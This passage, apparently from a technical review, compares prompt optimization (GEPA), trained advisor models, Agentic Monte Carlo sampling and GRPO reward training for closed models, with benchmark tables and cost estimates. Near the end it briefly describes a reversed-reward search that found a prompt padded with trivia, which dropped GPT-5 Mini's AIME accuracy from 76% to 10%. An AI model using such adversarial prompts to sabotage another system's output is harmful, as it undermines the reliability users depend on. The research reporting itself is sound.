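| HotpotQA (questions needing several articles) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| HoVer (finding evidence for claims) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (answering without leaking private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
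| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| AIME 2025 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

On average, GRPO used six times as many rollouts as GEPA and gained less than half as much. The paper's figure of 35 times fewer rollouts comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts. GEPA used most of its rollouts only to compare prompts on the validation set. It needed between 79 and 737 training rollouts to find its best prompts.

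The comparison is fair for someone limited to a few thousand rollouts, but it provides little evidence about longer training. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training used more than 200 times as many rollouts as these GRPO runs. GRPO also gained only one point on HotpotQA and lost one on IFBench, so it may be able to do better than it did in these runs. However, Agrawal and colleagues tried several settings by hand, and they found a similar gap on a version of HoVer when GRPO updated all the parameters instead of a LoRA adapter.

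GRPO scored highest on AIME, where better reasoning helps more than better instructions. Its lead was 9 correct answers out of 150 attempts (30 problems, five attempts each). Optimizing a prompt can also lower scores. A variant of GEPA that combines parts of different prompts scored 28.2 on IFBench, compared with 36.9 for the original prompt.

GEPA works the same way on a closed model. It raised GPT-4.1 mini's average on the six tasks from 53.0 to 65.2, and the runs cost $86 in total. After optimization, the firm's only added cost is for the extra text in the prompt. If the optimized prompt is 800 tokens longer and input tokens cost $2 per million, each query costs another $0.0016, while best-of-16 adds $0.15 to a one-cent answer.

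### Training an advisor

A fixed prompt has to work for every question. Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Advisor*, trained a small open-weight model to write advice for each question separately. During training, the advisor writes several pieces of advice for the same question. The closed model answers once with each piece in its prompt, and the grader scores the answers. GRPO then makes the advisor more likely to give the advice that led to better answers. Training treats the closed model as part of the grader, so it requires only that model's text output.

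One test asked GPT-4o mini to write reviews for five named readers, each with a preferred length that neither model knew. The reward was

$$R = \frac{1}{1 + |L - L^*|/L^*}$$

where $L$ is the review's length and $L^*$ is the reader's preferred length. For a reader who wants ten words, a review of 20 words earns 0.5 and one of 550 words earns about 0.02. Before training, the advisor recommended 500 to 600 words for this reader. Afterward it recommended 8 to 10, and the average reward over all five readers reached 0.94. GEPA barely improved on the starting prompt in this test.

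With 100 readers, the advisor reached 0.85. A prompt that listed every reader's preferred length scored only 0.63, about the same as a prompt without the list. However, a firm that already knew the preferences could add only the relevant reader's preference to the prompt, which would be a harder comparison. The advisor is more useful when the firm has only customers' ratings and must work out the preferences from them.

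Asawa and colleagues also tried three specialized tasks. They trained each advisor with a cheap closed model and then used it with a stronger one, without further training:

| Task and measure | Model used in training | Alone | With advisor | Stronger model | Alone | With advisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income tax, correct results | GPT-4.1 mini | 64.8% | 76.8% | GPT-5.2 | 67.2% | 85.6% |
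| Translation from Kalamang, similarity to a reference | GPT-4o mini | 33.1 | 45.8 | GPT-5 | 46.2 | 47.8 |
| Software repairs, average steps | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19.1 | 14.4 | Gemini 3 Pro | 31.7 | 26.3 |

GPT-5.2's 18-point gain on the tax test is impressive, but it amounts to only four or five of the 25 cases. On Kalamang, a language with very little written material, the advisor helped GPT-4o mini a great deal, but most of what it could add was redundant for GPT-5. On software repairs, both Gemini models solved as many problems as before in fewer steps. The reduction in steps works out to 17% for Gemini 3 Pro. The abstract gives it as 24.6%, which is the figure for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

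On the tax task, an untrained advisor lowered GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy from 64.8% to 52.0%. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, even a trained advisor did not significantly improve GPT-4o mini's results, presumably because a model with seven billion parameters could not supply any math knowledge that GPT-4o mini lacked.

Asawa and colleagues used open-weight models on the translation task to measure how much is lost by not training the large model. Reward training raised a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 31.2 to 42.4. Training a three-billion-parameter advisor for the same model instead raised the score to 39.0, achieving about 70% of the gain from training the model itself. Both scores were still rising when training ended, so the gap might have changed with longer training.

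Training on 200 examples, with 20 passes through them and eight pieces of advice per example in each pass, takes 32,000 answers from the closed model. The group estimated that this would cost thousands of dollars with GPT-5, so it trained with cheaper models. After training, the firm has to run the advisor for every question, and the closed model has to process the advice. For taxes, the closed model also made a first attempt before receiving the advisor's comments and trying again, which doubled the number of paid answers. The group tried to reduce advisor calls by letting the closed model decide when to call the advisor, but it rarely did.

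### Agentic Monte Carlo

An agent that shops on a website or carries out an experiment may take dozens of steps before it earns a reward. Best-of-$n$ sampling runs every attempt to the end, even if most went wrong early on. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) dropped weak attempts along the way.

Their aim was to sample from the policy that reinforcement learning would reach. Under a KL penalty, that policy is just the original model reweighted by $e^{R/\beta}$, so in principle the software can draw outputs from the original model and favor those with high rewards. The procedure, known as AMC, needs a small value model to predict how an unfinished attempt will turn out:

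1. The closed model attempts a set of training tasks, and the value model learns to predict the future reward from each intermediate state.
2. For a new task, the software starts 15 attempts in parallel.
3. At one or two fixed steps, it gives each attempt a weight based on the predicted reward. It then draws 15 attempts at random according to these weights, so promising attempts often appear more than once and weak ones tend to disappear.
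4. The attempts continue separately from there, and the software returns the one with the highest final reward.

The weight of an attempt in state $s_t$ is

$$w_t = w_{t-1}\; e^{V(s_t) - V(s_{t-1}) + r(s_{t-1})/\beta}, \qquad V(s_t) = \log \mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{(r(s_t) + \dots + r(s_T))/\beta}\bigr]$$

where $r(s_t)$ is the reward received in state $s_t$, and the average runs over the ways the original model might continue. If all attempts start from the same state and earn nothing until the end, the weights at the first draw are simply proportional to $e^{V(s_t)}$.

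For example, if one of two attempts is certain to earn 1, the other is certain to earn 0, and $\beta$ is 1, then the weights are $e$ and 1. Each draw therefore picks the good attempt 73% of the time, which raises the average reward of the two attempts from 0.5 to 0.73. But about 7% of the time, both draws pick the bad attempt, whereas best-of-2 would always keep the good one. The paper proves that with an accurate value model, binary rewards and one such draw, the average can't fall, but it also states that the best result sometimes can.

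Hwang and colleagues tested the method on three simulated environments: a shopping site, a science laboratory and a game in which agents craft items from recipes. The table shows the average reward, with 15 attempts per task for both sampling methods:

| Environment | Model | One attempt | Best-of-15 | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping (WebShop) | GPT-4.1 mini | 0.113 | 0.403 | 0.488 |
| Shopping (WebShop) | GPT-5.1 | 0.171 | 0.519 | 0.543 |
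| Laboratory (SciWorld) | GPT-4.1 mini | 0.250 | 0.616 | 0.673 |
| Laboratory (SciWorld) | GPT-5.1 | 0.090 | 0.533 | 0.597 |
| Crafting (TextCraft) | GPT-4.1 mini | 0.432 | 0.728 | 0.852 |
| Crafting (TextCraft) | GPT-5.1 | 0.691 | 0.889 | 0.790 |

Most of the improvement comes from making 15 attempts and keeping the best (best-of-15), which needs no value model. On the shopping site, best-of-15 accounts for 94% of GPT-5.1's gain. AMC adds more for weaker models, but on the crafting tasks GPT-5.1 did worse with AMC than with best-of-15 alone. The team suspects that GPT-5.1's attempts were so good and so similar that the value model couldn't distinguish them, and the software dropped some that would have succeeded. The team ran GPT-5.1 with reasoning off, which may explain why it did worse than GPT-4.1 mini in the laboratory. We don't know how much AMC would help GPT-5.1 with reasoning on,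 which is how most people use it.

The paper also reports that AMC can outperform GRPO. The group used GRPO to train its own version of a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on the laboratory tasks, after fixing a leak of 30% of the test tasks in the published training code. The trained model scored 0.182 with one attempt. AMC, using the same model without GRPO training, scored 0.133 with 5 attempts and 0.216 with 20.

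However, AMC had an advantage in this comparison because it used the simulator's own reward to pick the best of its attempts, while the GRPO figure was obtained without using the reward after training. When Hwang and colleagues gave the GRPO model 20 attempts too, it improved only to 0.187, because its attempts were nearly all alike. So when an accurate score is available while the model is in use, choosing from an untrained model's varied attempts can work better than training.

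AMC costs less than GRPO only for light use. Training AMC's value model cost $148, compared with $395 for GRPO, but the evaluation cost $211 for AMC with 20 attempts per task and $5 for GRPO with one. The totals were $358 for AMC and $401 for GRPO. A second evaluation of the same size would have raised them to $569 and $406. AMC can still save money by making a cheap closed model competitive with an expensive one. In the laboratory, GPT-4.1 mini with AMC scored higher than GPT-5.1 with best-of-15 and cost $0.06 per task, compared with $0.18.

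AMC also requires an environment that the software can copy or replay partway through. A simulated shop works, but an agent that places real orders or sends real emails can't make 15 attempts and keep the best one. The router firm's short answers have no intermediate steps to compare, so the firm would gain little from using AMC instead of best-of-$n$.

### Does reward training add abilities?

Researchers have argued since 2025 about whether reward training gives a model new abilities or only makes its good answers more frequent. A firm could get the same answers by sampling the original model often enough, but only if the training adds no new abilities.

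In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after training with rewards from a program that checks the answer. They measured pass@$k$, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. The trained models scored higher when $k$ was small, but the original models overtook them as $k$ rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of math problems, the original 32-billion-parameter model scored about nine percentage points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts.

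The two results are compatible, as an example with two problems shows. The original model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 1%. Training raises A to 90% but lowers B to zero:

| Attempts per problem | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 16 | 48% | 50% |
| 256 | 96% | 50% |

The trained model is far better for anyone who wants one answer, but it can no longer solve B. Yue and colleagues found that the original models could already produce the reasoning in the trained models' answers. Six training algorithms gave similar results. By contrast, training a model to imitate a stronger one extended the range of problems it could solve.

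One objection to pass@$k$ is that it counts lucky guesses as successes. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would find the right one within 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) raises a similar objection in response to Yue and colleagues, arguing that training encourages correct reasoning, which a count of correct final answers doesn't measure.

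To check whether correct answers were lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning for the hardest problems that the models solved. The original model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 grade-school problems and for five of six AIME problems, excluding one unclear case. Luck therefore doesn't explain most of these successes, though six problems is a small sample. The group also tested programming, where a guess can hardly succeed because the code has to pass a set of tests.

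Better evidence against the general claim comes from training on tasks that the original model could not do. The survey *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025) describes a study in which long training on new kinds of reasoning tasks led to solutions that the original model lacked entirely. Prakash and Buvanesh's model learned to solve networks it could not solve before, once its training also included easier ones. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training on an ordered sequence of problems can give a model abilities it did not originally have.

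These findings don't refute Yue and colleagues, who studied common methods and models and themselves suggested that longer training or better exploration might change the result. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) likewise concludes that current training mostly preserves the set of problems a model can solve. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) attributes the shrinkage of this set to an early stage of training, when the policy keeps choosing tokens that have already earned rewards and rarely tries others that might be better. The evidence best fits the view in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), another survey, that training makes a model more reliable at tasks it can already do and may add new abilities just beyond them.

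For most firms, the dispute matters less than the cost of sampling. Even if the original model can solve a problem once in 256 attempts, the firm has to pay for all 256 and recognize the right one. Yue and colleagues point out that pass@$k$ measures what a model can do rather than its practical usefulness. Sampling is a realistic substitute for training when the model succeeds fairly often, a program can check the result and there are few queries.

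Prompts and advisors can give the model information it didn't have, so their limit is different. The Kalamang advisor learned from 200 translated sentences and gave GPT-4o mini information it lacked. A few sentences of advice are less likely to teach a model a long chain of reasoning, which may be why GEPA scored lower than GRPO on AIME and the advisor made no difference on MATH-500.

### When the owner changes the model

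With these methods, unlike with fine-tuning, everything the firm has trained or written stays outside the closed model, so the firm can try it on a successor the day that model comes out.

Best-of-$n$ sampling requires no retraining when a new model replaces the old one. The firm only needs to measure the new success rate and adjust $n$. If the new model answers correctly 30% of the time instead of 10%, five of its answers are about as likely to include a correct one as 16 from the old model, which weakens the case for paying $10,000 for training.

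Prompts optimized for one model often help another, though some of the gain is lost. When Agrawal and colleagues ran prompts developed for Qwen3-8B on GPT-4.1 mini, the average score rose by 9.0 points, about three-quarters of the gain from prompts developed for GPT-4.1 mini itself. The prompts for HotpotQA kept nearly 90% of their benefit, but those for AIME kept only a third. Repeating the search costs only around $14 per task.

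A new model may also need a new prompt search, because models can react to wording in unexpected ways. In another experiment, the same group reversed the reward and searched for a prompt that would make GPT-5 Mini fail at AIME. The resulting prompt added trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins to otherwise normal instructions. Accuracy fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model ended its answers with the placeholder from the formatting instructions instead of a number. A sentence that was harmless with an old model could conceivably cause similar trouble with a new one.

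Advisors have transferred between different companies' models as well as between versions of the same model. The one trained to advise GPT-4o mini on review length raised the reward of Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet from 0.43 to 0.84. AMC's value model probably transfers too. When Hwang and colleagues trained it on attempts by Llama models and used it with GPT-4.1 mini, it beat best-of-15 in all three environments, though by less than a value model trained on GPT-4.1 mini's own attempts.

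A stronger successor can also make the old prompt, advisor or value model useless or harmful, as GPT-5.1 did for AMC on the crafting tasks. The firm should therefore test each new model with and without these additions. It can reuse its questions and grader, provided it has kept some questions out of training.
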